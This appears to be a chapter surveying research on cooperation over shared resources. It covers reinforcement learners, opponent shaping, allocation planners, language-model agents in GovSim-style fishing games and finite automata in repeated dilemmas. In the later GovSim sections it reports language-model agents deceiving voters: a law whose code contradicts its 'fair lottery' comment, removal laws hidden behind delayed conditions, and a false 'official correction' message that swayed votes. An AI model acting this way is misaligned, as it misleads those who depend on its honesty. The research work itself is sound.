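A designer can also restrict learning agents by giving them smaller neural networks, which can represent fewer rules than large ones. This policy-class restriction excludes rules that are too complicated, whether or not they are harmful.

In one comparison, Perolat and colleagues mixed agents whose networks had one layer of five units between input and output with agents whose networks had two layers of 32. The larger network can compute anything the smaller one can. Perolat and colleagues published the payoff diagram but drew no conclusion from it in their text. If the curve for large networks were higher in every mix, each agent would do better with a large network. If the group's average payoff also fell as more agents had large networks, a limit on network size would benefit the group, but no agent would accept it voluntarily.

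*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) discusses the effect of network size in two other games. In Gathering, two agents collect apples that reappear after a fixed time, and each can temporarily remove the other by hitting it twice with a beam. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and both earn more if they are close together when one catches it. Agents with larger networks attacked each other more in Gathering but hunted together more in Wolfpack.

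Leibo and colleagues attribute this to how hard each behaviour is to learn. Collecting apples hardly depends on what the other agent does, but hitting a moving rival requires aim. A lone wolf only has to find the prey, but wolves hunting together must first meet, or one must wait near the prey for the other. A larger network makes the harder behaviour easier to learn, whether that behaviour is hostile or cooperative. Limiting network size therefore reduced conflict in the apple game and cooperation in the wolf game. A designer could not have predicted this difference from the payoffs alone, because both games can have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

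These results don't show what a smaller network would do in Perolat and colleagues' orchard. Stripping a patch is easy to learn, but aiming the beam and leaving enough apples for the patch to regrow are harder, so a small network might prevent both conflict and restraint. Gathering can't settle the question because its apples reappear however many the agents take.

More patient agents were less cooperative in both of Leibo and colleagues' games, although patience supports cooperation in the theory of repeated games. An attack in Gathering takes time now and brings more apples later, so it is more attractive to a patient agent. The agents reacted only to what they currently saw, so their patience could not help them sustain an agreement based on past behaviour.

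### A signal with no meaning

Danassis, Erden and Faltings took the opposite approach in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* and gave agents more to base their decisions on. They simulated a fishery with up to 64 agents, each of which chooses an effort between 0 and 1 in every round. An agent's catch is normally its effort multiplied by s/(2S), where s is the current stock and S is the stock in an unfished sea. If x fish remain after the catch, the next stock is

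x · e^(1 − x/S).

Fishing carries no penalty, so an agent that considers only the current round should always fish at full effort. If all N agents do this, they empty the sea in one round when S is at most 0.5N. When S is above about 0.79N, the stock survives even if everyone fishes at full effort, but so few fish remain that catches are poor.

Each agent sees only its own effort and catch from the previous round. It could in principle work out from these how full the sea was, since catch divided by effort is s/(2S). The Halibut Commission used catch rates in a similar way. But an agent that rests for a round gets no such information, and no agent knows what the others are about to do.

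Danassis and colleagues added a number that all agents could see and that cycled through a fixed range, like the days of the week. The number carried no information about the fish. The agents could ignore it, so they could still learn any strategy they could have learned without it.

The number helps because it lets agents coordinate without exchanging messages. If eight agents each fish with probability one half in every round, more than four fish at once in 36% of rounds. This never happens if four of them fish when the number is odd and the other four when it is even. Game theorists call such an arrangement a correlated equilibrium if no agent gains by departing from it alone, and traffic lights are the usual example.

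In some simulations, agents learned to take turns without anyone assigning the turns. In one run with four agents and a signal that cycled from 1 to 4, two agents fished on 1 and 3 and the other two on 2 and 4. When four agents sustained the same fishery without a signal, all of them fished in every round at about 40% effort. In another run, two agents took turns on the first two numbers and both rested on the third, possibly to let the stock recover.

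Agents can catch more by fishing steadily than by taking turns. If the two agents in the last example fished at full effort on their turns, the model implies that they would have caught about 11% more by each fishing at a third of full effort in every round. But steady effort is hard to learn while the other agents are still experimenting. A signal makes it easier to learn to take turns, which is somewhat less productive but keeps the stock alive.

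The signal was most useful when fish were scarce. Across a wide range of conditions, it raised the total catch by 258% on average and by up to 3,306%. These percentages are large partly because groups without the signal often depleted the stock early and so caught very little. The range of fisheries that a group could sustain was also 46% wider on average with the signal. When fish were abundant, the gain in total catch fell below 10%, and learning took 14% longer than without the signal.

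The number of signal values did not have to match the number of agents. With 32 agents, 16 values raised the total catch by 263% and 48 values by 474%. Danassis and colleagues suggest that more values make more joint strategies possible, including ones with rest periods. They report that catches remained fairly equal, whereas territories in the orchard could increase inequality.

Even with the signal, groups of 64 agents failed to sustain any tested fishery whose size was 80% or less of what can survive full effort by everyone. Success also depended on the learning method. The agents used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much a single update can change a policy. With another method, DDPG, Danassis and colleagues found no sustainable strategies, with or without the signal. They suspect that PPO's small steps prevented catastrophic mistakes. This is plausible, since players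 in the token game would also have settled down if they had moved only part of the way towards their best reply each round.

The agents that took turns had also learned together. An agent that ignored the signal and fished at full effort every round would catch more than the others, at least at first. The results do not establish whether the others would keep taking turns if such an agent joined them.

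### Messages between valves

Agents that can send messages can share information about the resource and their own plans. Pretorius compared seven learning systems in a simulated water plant with four valves, each controlled by an agent that earns a reward for the water it delivers. An open valve lets through 0.025 units per step. The plant starts with 0.5 units and gains a constant amount each step, regardless of how full it is. The episode ends if the plant runs dry. If it gains 0.1 units per step, all four valves can stay open. If it gains 0.03, they must stay shut about 70% of the time for the water to last 1,000 steps.

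In one system, the agents learned independently. In three others, they shared information such as observations or policies with their neighbours, and in the remaining three they also learned to send messages. The connected agents counted a tenth of their neighbours' rewards as their own, so they were not entirely selfish.

When water was scarce, agents with messages generally kept their valves shut less than agents without them. Pretorius suggests that the agents with messages coordinated better, while the others had to hold back more to keep the plant from running dry. But less restraint is an advantage only if the water lasts. At the lowest inflow tested, agents in three of the four systems without messages became less restrained, which Pretorius interprets as short-sighted overuse.

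Pretorius mixed restrained and greedy policies and compared their payoffs to find the equilibria. Most systems had an equilibrium that was wasteful or divided the water unequally. The independent learners had one equilibrium with two restrained and two greedy agents and another with all four restrained, but small disturbances could upset both. NeurComm was the only system in which no agent had an incentive to switch from restraint to greed. The incentive remained in the other two systems with messages, so messages alone were not enough to remove it.

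In this test, Pretorius counted a policy as cooperative if it kept the valve shut more than 35% of the time. But with the inflow used, the valves had to stay shut 40% of the time for the water to last all 100 steps. Four agents that kept their valves shut just over 35% of the time would count as cooperative and still empty the plant after about fifty steps.

### Learning rules that anticipate other learners

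Opponent shaping is a later approach than independent learning. An agent using it takes into account that the other agents are learning too and that its own behaviour affects what they learn. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) reduces several earlier opponent-shaping methods to a small change in the learning rule.

An ordinary learner makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the agent's average in that situation. The difference is called the action's advantage. Duque and colleagues add a term for its effect on the other agent:

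adjusted advantage = own advantage now + w × (sum of own past advantages) × (other's advantage now).

The weight w determines how much the second term counts, and older advantages count for less. Suppose w is 0.5 and an action is worth +1 to the agent but −1 to the other. If the agent's past advantages add up to +2, the adjusted advantage is 1 + 0.5 × 2 × (−1) = 0, so the agent has no reason to repeat the action. If they add up to −2, the adjusted advantage is 2, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat it. The agent therefore learns to benefit others when its past interactions have gone well, and to harm them when those interactions have gone badly.

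In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents with this rule learned something close to tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. This behaviour requires memory, so Perolat and colleagues' agents, which saw only a picture of the present, could not have learned it. The agents that Duque and colleagues trained for an orchard game could also take the previous steps into account.

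That game, Commons Harvest Open, comes from *Melting Pot 2.0* and has seven agents and six patches of apples. In the tests, five copies of the trained agent shared the orchard with two agents that exploited any restraint. The five copies scored an average of 1.63, on a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a baseline agent trained to exploit others scores 1. No other method averaged more than 0.94. The copies kept more patches alive for longer, even though the two exploiters could strip them. Duque and colleagues followed the rules of an earlier contest and tested the best of ten trained agents, so a typical training run might do worse.

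A simpler way to encourage cooperation is to reward every agent for the group's total. In a negotiation game, Duque and colleagues found that agents trained this way did well with each other, but ordinary selfish learners exploited them. Agents with the adjusted rule cooperated with each other and resisted exploitation by an opponent that always made the highest demand.

The rule needs more information than independent learning, because during training each agent has to estimate how much the others gain or lose. It also doesn't remove the wasteful equilibria. Duque and colleagues prove that the extra term has no effect once the agents are in a Nash equilibrium, so the rule can steer agents towards a better equilibrium while they learn but doesn't help them leave a bad one they have already reached. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) presents a version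 for larger groups, in which each agent adds up the advantages of all the others.

### Planners that learn to divide the resource

A planner can change how much of the resource each agent receives instead of changing how agents learn. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, trained a planner to divide a common fund among human players, who could pay money back with interest or keep it. They trained neural networks to behave like human players, then used these simulated players to train the planner by reinforcement learning. The planner learned to redistribute money in a way that produced a large surplus and roughly equal gains for players. A simpler rule based on the planner's behaviour worked about as well and was more popular with the players.

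Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, trained a similar planner for a simulated network of 50 agents. Each agent shares a pool with its neighbours and also belongs to each neighbour's pool. Cooperating agents contribute to these pools, the contributions grow by up to 50%, and the planner decides how to divide the result. An agent with less than a minimum amount of the resource cannot contribute. The agents tend to copy neighbours who earn more, rather than learning from their own rewards.

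Two familiar ways of dividing the pools failed. With equal shares, agents that contributed nothing received as much as contributors, so cooperation collapsed and almost everyone ended up poor. With shares in proportion to contributions, about half of the agents kept cooperating. The others received nothing, became too poor to contribute and could never recover, which raised the Gini coefficient to about 0.65. On networks with a few highly connected agents, the trained planner kept nearly all agents cooperating for 200 steps, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3. On two other types of network, some runs deteriorated in the last 100 steps.

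The planner needed considerable help to learn this. Oin and colleagues counted a training run as successful if more than 90% of agents cooperated in the final evaluation. Without guidance, none of the eight runs succeeded, since cooperation could collapse after poor early decisions and was difficult to restore. Initially training the planner to imitate equal and proportional sharing also produced no successes. Seven of eight runs succeeded when Oin and colleagues added a third rule to imitate, based on Koster and colleagues' work, which blends equal and proportional sharing according to the state of the pool. They phased out the imitation halfway through training, so the final policy could depart from these rules.

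Oin and colleagues also derived simpler rules from what the planner had learned. For networks where some agents have many more neighbours than others, the rule protects poorly connected agents from poverty, rewards contributions by moderately connected ones, and limits how much the most connected can accumulate. This rule performed almost as well as the planner and was more reliable when the network or other conditions changed.

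Koster and colleagues' planner governed people, and Oin and colleagues' planner governed agents that copied each other. Neither has governed reinforcement learners, which learn from their own rewards and might exploit a sharing rule in ways that agents that only copy their neighbours would never try.

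## Language-model agents that share a lake and write its laws

By exhausting a stock many times, reinforcement learners discover that it can run out. A language-model agent can read the rules, discuss them with the other agents in ordinary language and work out the sustainable catch before anyone has fished. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation) to test whether such agents do this. Several later studies adapt GovSim.

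### The GovSim lake

Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide in private how much to catch, and the simulation then announces every agent's catch. The agents talk freely, and the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, before the next month begins. A run lasts at most twelve months and ends early if less than 5 tons remain. All five agents normally run on the same model, and their instructions favour neither greed nor restraint.

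The group can take 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely, or 10 tons per agent. If each agent takes 11 tons a month, the stock falls to 90, then 70, then 30 tons, and the group empties the lake in the fourth month. If each takes 20, they empty it in the first month. Unlike the players in the token game, who learned only the group's total, these agents know how much each of them took, so they could follow trigger strategies. The agreements they reach in discussion are not binding.

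Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models in the lake and in two scenarios with the same arithmetic, a shared pasture and a polluted river. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, with groups that lasted all twelve months in 8 of 15 runs. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 and GPT-4-turbo in 6. Most of the others never completed a run, and several emptied the resource in the first month. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are out of date, but the tests Piatti and colleagues used to explain the failures are still informative.

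### What talk contributes

One test removed the discussion for the four models that had completed more than a tenth of their runs. Overuse rose by 22%. With discussion, the agents in most conversations settled on a limit at or below what the resource could bear. Negotiation made up 54% of what they said and information another 45%. Excuses and punishment together came to 1%, whereas the human players in the token experiments scolded whoever had broken the agreement. (GPT-4-turbo did the classifying, and a human check agreed with its finer categories 72% of the time.)

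Discussion cannot help a group that fails in the first month, because the agents harvest before they first talk. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, attribute most of the early collapses to this. They reran the lake scenario three times for each of twelve models. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 lasted twelve months every time, and the other nine collapsed within about two months. GPT-4-turbo's agents caught an average of 10 tons a month each, but GPT-4o's caught only about 6, so they missed about 40% of the possible harvest.

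Piatti and colleagues also tried a prompt based on the moral question "What if everybody does that?" It told each agent that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Groups given this prompt lasted four months longer on average. The prompt combines a moral consideration with a limit the agents would otherwise have to calculate, and supplying that limit may explain much of the effect. In the replication, agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, took 20 tons each in the first month without the message. With it, they took an average of exactly 10 tons a month.

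Arithmetic can't be the only difficulty, though. Curvo and colleagues wrote a mathematically equivalent scenario in which housemates have to clear away rubbish before their house becomes unlivable. Five of the models that had emptied the lake, including GPT-4o-mini, kept the house habitable for twelve months in every run. The agents also discussed taking turns, which they had not done in the fishing scenario. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models gave more weight to avoiding a loss than to securing a gain, or that they had learned to share chores from their training text.

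Groups that agreed on a norm could not always defend it. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months, then added a fifth that knew nothing of their agreements and was told to maximise its own profit. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and catches became much less equal. In some runs the original agents persuaded the newcomer to limit itself to a sustainable catch. Four agents can also save the lake by fishing less themselves, since 20 tons for a greedy agent and 7.5 for each of the others still add up to a sustainable 50, but this rewards greed. Curvo and colleagues instead mixed different models. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents persuaded one GPT-4o-mini agent to cut its catch after the first month, and the group lasted twelve months in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, one run in three succeeded, and with three, the group always collapsed immediately.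 A restrained majority of four was not always enough, since four GPT-4-turbo agents with one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted less than four months on average.

### Newer models, with and without discussion

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, used eight models from 2025 and 2026 in a harsher version of the lake. An agent that has less than 7 tons in a round, counting its savings, drops out for good. In one set of 40 runs, the agents could talk but not make laws, and the lake kept its full capacity. Of these runs, 29 (72.5%) lasted twelve rounds. The best model of 2024 reached 53.3%, but the two figures are only loosely comparable. The older one includes the pasture and the river, which the models found harder. In the newer one, a run counts as lasting even if only one agent is left, and every agent that drops out reduces the demand on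 the lake.

Results also differed between the models. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini took exactly the 35 tons a round that they needed and never lost a member. Those on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 overfished in every round and emptied the lake in under three rounds on average. Those on Mistral Large 3 never overfished, so the lake was full at the start of every round, but on average more than three of the five starved because they caught too little. Most of the eight models are small or medium-sized versions, so these results may understate what the strongest models of 2026 can do.

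The effect of discussion also depends on how the agents' instructions describe their relations. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, kept the discussion and added statements about the agents' relations, such as how far they trusted one another, in tests of GPT-4.1 and three other models. Groups with good stated relations generally managed the lake better than groups with bad ones, and in groups of three the difference was clear in 10 of 12 comparisons. But groups with good stated relations did not reliably do better than groups told nothing about their relations. In groups of five, Llama 3.3 70B often improved, GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and the other two models improved in some arrangements and got worse in others.

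Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested agents that cannot talk. Four of them draw on a pool of $120 that doubles each round up to its limit. Five of the six models in the main comparison, including GPT-5 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, kept the pool from running out for twelve rounds in all five runs. The sixth, o4-mini, failed in three of its five runs. One of the successful models, GPT-4o-mini, had immediately emptied the lake in Curvo and colleagues' study, so Borah's game is probably easier than GovSim. The payoffs support this. An agent gains $1 for each $3 it takes, but every agent also receives a payment equal to a quarter of what remains in the pool, so taking $3 reduces the taker's own payment by 75 cents and leaves an immediate net gain of only 25 cents. In GovSim, an agent keeps everything it catches.

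Borah built this game to study unequal extraction rights. In one version, a "boss" chooses last, after seeing what the others took, but has the same limit of $30 a round. In another, a "king" also chooses last and may take everything that remains. In a third, the king may also lie to the others about the size of the pool. Across eleven models, the survival rate fell by an average of 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king that could lie. With GPT-5, the pool survived in every run with a boss and in none with a king, so the cap made a large difference. GPT-4o's groups lasted twelve rounds in every run with an honest king. In the run that Borah shows in detail, the king took little until the final round, when it took a large share and there was no future harvest left to protect.

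Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, removed the discussion from GovSim and compared different instructions for reasoning. Agents that predicted what the others would do and then chose their best reply had a total gain of 207. Yuan and colleagues attribute such failures to the similarity of the agents. An agent that predicts a copy of itself only repeats its own reasoning, and all the copies then respond in the same way. The gain rose to 400 when each agent worked out a division of labour from the shared description and took the part that fitted its publicly known role. The role gives identical agents a reason to act differently, much like the meaningless number that Danassis and colleagues showed to their learners.

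### How the agents make laws

Agents in the original GovSim can only make promises, but in Rehm's version, GovSim-SelfGovern, they can also bind each other with laws. Each round, after the harvest and the discussion, each agent may propose one law, written as a short Python function. A law can cap catches, confiscate part of any catch above the cap, move resources between the agents' savings and a common treasury, or remove an agent from the lake. The agents still decide how much to catch each round, unlike agents whose whole strategy is a program written once. According to Rehm, agents in an earlier variant by Faulkner and colleagues elected a leader who could steer the discussion but could not limit anyone's catch.

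A program first runs each proposed law on a copy of the current lake. It rejects any law that creates or destroys resources, or that sets a cap so low that an agent would have less than 7 tons, counting its savings. The agent that proposed the law sees what went wrong and may revise it twice. Voters then receive a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects, but not its code. If a majority approves, the law runs at the start of every later round until the agents repeal or amend it.

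Rehm varied how much the lake could supply. Each condition had 40 runs, five for each of the eight models, and the runs with and without laws started from the same random seeds. A run counts as a success if it lasts twelve rounds and nobody starves. An agent that the others remove by law does not count as starved, so a successful run may end with a single agent at the lake.

| Supply | Capacity of the lake | Sustainable catch per round | Need of five agents | Success without laws | Success with laws |
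|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 throughout | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| No slack | Falls from 100 to 65 | 35 on average, 32.5 at the end | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls from 100 to 56 | 28 at the end | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

### Laws under abundance

When fish were plentiful, 12 pairs of runs succeeded only with laws and 3 only without them. If laws made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in about 3.5% of such experiments (p = .035). But Rehm tested six such differences, which made it more likely that at least one would look large by chance. Correcting for this raises p to .211, so the benefit is plausible but not established. Five of the eight models did better with laws. Haiku 4.5 accounted for nearly half of the net gain, rising from zero successes in five runs to four, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one.

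It is also unclear how the laws helped, because overfishing hardly fell. On average, groups caught more than the sustainable amount in 20.8% of rounds without laws and 19.8% with them, but the change differed between models. Haiku 4.5's groups overfished in every round without laws and in about 47% of rounds with them. Groups of the larger of two Qwen models from Alibaba overfished more often with laws, in 35% of rounds instead of 7%, yet succeeded in every run with them. The measure counts a catch of 51 tons the same as a catch of 90, so laws may have prevented the ruinous catches but not the small excesses.

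Some of the improvement came from preventing starvation rather than saving fish. Under abundance, the smaller model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, kept its lake going for twelve rounds in all ten runs and overfished equally rarely with and without laws. But some of its agents starved in two of the five runs without laws, while none starved with laws. A law can ensure that everyone gets 7 tons even if the group already catches the right amount in total.

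The agents made 2,171 valid proposals in the main runs with laws and enacted 24.5% of them. Catch caps made up 46.6% of proposals and passed 35.4% of the time, while welfare payments made up 29.5% and passed 23.4% of the time. Caps passed between 33% and 38% of the time at every level of supply, so agents were about as willing to limit their catches when doing so could not save them as when it could.

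### When no cap is low enough

Once the lake's capacity has fallen to 56 tons, at most 28 tons grow back each round. To preserve the stock, a cap would have to average 5.6 tons for each of the five agents, but an agent without savings starves on less than 7. The test rejects any cap below 7 tons for agents without savings. If all five agents take 7 tons, a full lake of 56 tons shrinks, after regrowth, to 42 tons in the first round and 14 in the second, which is too little for the third. GPT-5.4 Mini's groups collapsed after seven rounds in all ten runs under fatal scarcity, with or without the power to make laws.

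Restraint in the early rounds doesn't solve the problem either, because a shrinking lake cannot hold the fish the agents spare. They would have to catch the early surplus and save it outside the lake. Saving it can keep everyone alive when supply exactly matches need over the twelve rounds, but few groups managed it. Laws prolonged these runs only from 7.4 to 8.6 rounds on average.

Four agents need exactly 28 tons a round, so the shrunken lake can feed four indefinitely but not five. The group has to find another 7 tons a round elsewhere or remove a member, and the dispute moves from how much each agent may catch to which agents may fish.

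The agents recognised this. Under fatal scarcity they proposed 147 laws that could remove members, nearly a quarter of all their proposals, and passed five. Agents almost never wrote a name into such a law. They wrote a general rule, such as removing whoever had fished for the shortest time, and learned from the test whom it would affect. If the test picked somebody else, the author voted for its own law 66% of the time. If it picked the author, this fell to 19%. (These figures include the runs with a stocked treasury described below.)

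Many of the laws would also have removed more agents than a healthy lake required. Of the 118 laws whose test selected someone for immediate removal, 91 would have removed at least two agents. Only one of those 91 passed, and it was written by an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A comment in the law's code described a fair lottery, but the code ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. The law removed four of the five agents, including its author, and passed by three votes to two because three of the agents it removed voted for it. The remaining agent reached the twelfth round, which is the only success behind the 2.5% in the table.

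### Reasoning, a treasury and a single lawmaker

Rehm then changed one condition at a time under fatal scarcity, again with 40 runs each.

| Change | Success | Agents at the lake after twelve rounds, average over all runs | Laws enacted per run | Removal laws passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 0.45 | 3.7 | 5 of 147 |
| Extended reasoning | 27.5% | 0.82 | 10.6 | 47 of 156 |
| Treasury of 100 tons | 27.5% | 1.40 | 5.0 | 5 of 49 |
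| Single lawmaker | 15.0% | 0.47 | 3.3 | 32 of 32 |

The models approved far more laws of every kind when they used extended reasoning, working through the problem at greater length before proposing and deciding. The passage rate for catch caps rose from 33% to 87%, but five agents could not get enough food under caps, and all eleven successful groups had removed members. Rehm notes that this benefit of reasoning conflicts with reports that stronger reasoners cooperate less in other social dilemmas. Not every model benefited, as Qwen 3.5 Flash's groups lasted more than ten rounds on average without extended reasoning and fewer than three with it.

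The treasury produced the same success rate by making it unnecessary to remove members. Once the lake has shrunk, five agents together fall 7 tons short each round, which a treasury of 100 tons could cover for fourteen rounds. Ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. The agents still had to pass a law before the treasury could pay anyone, and GPT-5.4 Nano, OpenAI's smallest model in the comparison, never proposed one. Mistral Small 4's agents passed a law that topped up poor members' savings without deducting the payments from the treasury. The law had passed the test because nobody was poor at the time. Whenever a payment later fell due, the program cancelled it because it would have created resources from nothing.

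A single lawmaker could enact its valid proposals without a vote, and no law could remove the lawmaker. Every removal law took effect, but only two of the eight models had any successes. The difference from majority voting could also be due to chance (p = .062). The lawmaker enacted slightly fewer laws than the majority had, so Rehm could not separate the effects of concentrating power and passing fewer laws. Under majority voting, someone had to write a suitable law in time and then get it passed, and having a single lawmaker removed only the second requirement.

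Timing may have mattered a great deal. All seven groups that first removed a member in the opening three rounds succeeded, compared with only one of the six that waited until the second half of the run. Rehm warns that groups healthy enough to pass laws early might have survived anyway. The late action resembles what other researchers saw when agents shared an energy reserve and drew it down too quickly.

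### What the voters see

Some removal laws contained a condition that had not yet been met, such as a stock below a certain level, so the test showed nobody leaving and the ballot listed no removal among the law's immediate effects. In the runs with voting under fatal scarcity, these laws passed 34.1% of the time, against 6.2% for laws whose ballot named an agent to be removed. An agent running on the larger Qwen model wrote one such law, which passed by five votes to none. Its ballot showed all five agents as active, but the law removed four of them two rounds later.

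Laws with and without such conditions may also differ in other ways, so Rehm took one law from an earlier run and changed only the stock level that triggers the removal. This comparison used two-fifths of about 2,400 ballots. Voters approved the removal 8.3% of the time when it was immediate and the ballot named the agent, and 54.7% of the time when it would happen later and the ballot named nobody. When voters saw the full code instead of the summary, these rates fell to 4.2% and 35.4%. Two-thirds of the voters' explanations for the delayed version mentioned the removal, so most of them had noticed it.

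In a follow-up, a ballot that announced the immediate removal of one unnamed agent got 15% approval, so hiding the name explains only a small part of the gap. Delay mattered more, although naming the agent that a delayed law would remove still reduced approval from 55% to 33%. Nearly all of the drop came from voters who saw their own name. Changing the form of the ballot is a change to information in the sense used earlier, because it affects which laws the agents pass but not which laws they can pass.

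Rehm also added short notes to the prompt while keeping a simpler removal law the same. Without a note, agents under fatal scarcity accepted their own removal on 34% of ballots. A note praising sacrifice for the community raised this to 91%, and a note telling them to put their own survival first lowered it to 2.5%. Rehm treats the effect of the sacrifice note as an upper limit, because that note also endorsed removal and promised a reward. Telling voters that removal required a documented violation and a prior warning reduced approval for removing another agent by 28 percentage points, while telling them that the agent would not survive reduced it by only 10.

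These 5,760 ballots provide fewer than 5,760 independent observations, because Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answers in every repetition when run without extended reasoning. The voters also had no history together and judged one law in one message. In the full game, they would have had earlier conversations and catches to consider.

Messages from outside can also change the vote if agents believe them. In an exploratory test on Qwen 3.5 Flash, Rehm searched for a message that would make voters approve a removal while fish were plentiful. The most effective one was worded as an official correction and falsely claimed that the lake could no longer feed everyone, that the agent facing removal had agreed to leave, and that it would receive support afterwards. Approval rose from 3 of 40 ballots to 37.

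## Strategies fixed in advance as programs

Rehm's agents wrote their laws as code but still decided each round how much to catch. An agent can also write its whole strategy as a program before the first round and let the program play. Game theorists have studied such programs since the 1980s, and some of their results show that players can cooperate because their programs are limited. Language models can now write the programs, which makes experiments with hundreds of agents practical.

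### Players that cannot count the rounds

In the classical result, two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times, say twenty. In each round both earn 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other player nothing. Cooperating throughout would give each player 60 points. But both know which round is last, so no threat can deter defection in that round or, by the same logic, in any earlier one. By this argument, called backward induction, both players defect in every round and earn 20 points each.

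*Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Neyman, 1985) showed that cooperation can survive if the players are finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes an action, and the next state depends on the current one and on what the other player just did. Tit-for-tat needs only two states, one that cooperates and one that defects. *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory* (Rubinstein, 2021) treats such a machine as an abstract description of how a player reasons.

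Suppose both players use tit-for-tat. A player who defects before round 20 gains 1 point at once but loses 3 in the next round, when the other defects in return. Round 20 has no next round, so the only way to beat the 60 points from constant cooperation is to cooperate for nineteen rounds and then defect, which earns 61. Every round until then looks the same, so a machine must count rounds to defect only in the last one, and this takes 20 states. A machine with fewer states would return to an earlier state before round 20 and repeat its earlier actions. If both players are limited to 19 states, neither can make the profitable change, so tit-for-tat against tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium.

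The limit has to bind both players for this to work exactly. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) adds that both players must know about the limit, and know that the other knows, because backward induction starts from what each expects the other to do at the end. Even then, the limit only makes cooperation possible. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because a machine that always defects needs only one state and is the best reply to another that always defects.

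Most of the cooperation can survive even if only one player is limited. A player who can count the rounds earns 61 points against tit-for-tat by defecting in the last round, and leaves the other with 57. The limited player may expect this, but can only prevent it by defecting first, in round 19, which takes 19 states. With 18 or fewer it can do no better than tit-for-tat, and the two cooperate for nineteen rounds out of twenty. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) describes the same outcome when using memory lowers one player's payoff but not the other's. In *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman generalizes this to long games, where it is enough to limit the smaller of the two machines.

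The limits in Neyman's theorem are also much looser than in the tit-for-tat example. *Computer Science and Game Theory* summarises the 1985 result for a game of n rounds in which mutual cooperation pays 3. If the game is long enough and both machines have between n^(1/k) and n^k states, some equilibrium gives each player an average of more than 3 − 1/k per round. With k = 3 and 1,000 rounds, the range would run from 10 states to a billion, so most of the permitted machines could count to 1,000. The limit stops mattering only when the machines are enormous. In a twenty-round game, a player can face 1,048,575 different histories of the other's moves, and a machine with one state for each could carry out any strategy.

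Cooperation between machines that can count rounds depends on the players using a pattern so complicated that a machine needs all its states to follow it and has none left for counting. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that such a pattern breaks down with any noise, for instance if a player occasionally misreads a move. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, doubt that this mechanism explains why people cooperate, since the strategies are complex and require large automata.

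An equilibrium between two players is also a poor guide to what happens in a population where players copy whoever does best. Tit-for-tat earns 60 points against itself and 57 against a program that defects in round 20. That program earns 61 against tit-for-tat and 58 against itself, so it does better than tit-for-tat against either program and should spread if anyone can use it. Once it is common, a program that defects from round 19 earns 59 against it and spreads in turn. In *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar found in simulations that cooperation does eventually die out this way, though partial cooperation can last a long time first. He attributes the success of cooperation in political scientist Robert Axelrod's evolutionary simulation to the restricted set of strategies it included.

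### When complexity has a price

Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with the same kind of machine. In his model, the game repeats forever and players may choose machines of any finite size. They care first about their average payoff and prefer a machine with fewer states only when the payoffs are equal.

Two tit-for-tat machines cooperate forever in this game, so neither ever enters the state that defects. Each player can therefore drop that state and avoid the penalty for it without losing a point. But the smaller machine cooperates unconditionally, and the other player can exploit it by always defecting. Trigger strategies fail for the same reason, and Rubinstein proved that no solution of his model produces full cooperation. In a fishery, inspectors who never catch anyone would be like the unused state, and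 crews would be tempted to stop paying for them.

In Rubinstein's model, players keep a machine's punishing states only if the machine also uses them when nobody deviates. The players can arrange this by taking turns to defect while the other cooperates. On its turn, a machine keeps defecting until the other has cooperated, so its player uses the same state to collect the payoff from defecting and to punish a refusal to cooperate. With the payoffs above and equal turns, each player averages 2 points a round, halfway between the payoffs for mutual defection and full cooperation.

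Halpern and Pass nevertheless explain cooperation in a game of known length by deducting points for memory use. If a player values each round 10% less than the one before, the extra point from defecting in round 20 is worth only 0.135 points at the start, and the extra point from defecting in the last round of a 100-round game is worth about 0.00003. Even a tiny deduction for counting rounds then outweighs the gain. The deduction for tit-for-tat must be no larger than the one for unconditional cooperation, though, or Rubinstein's objection applies again.

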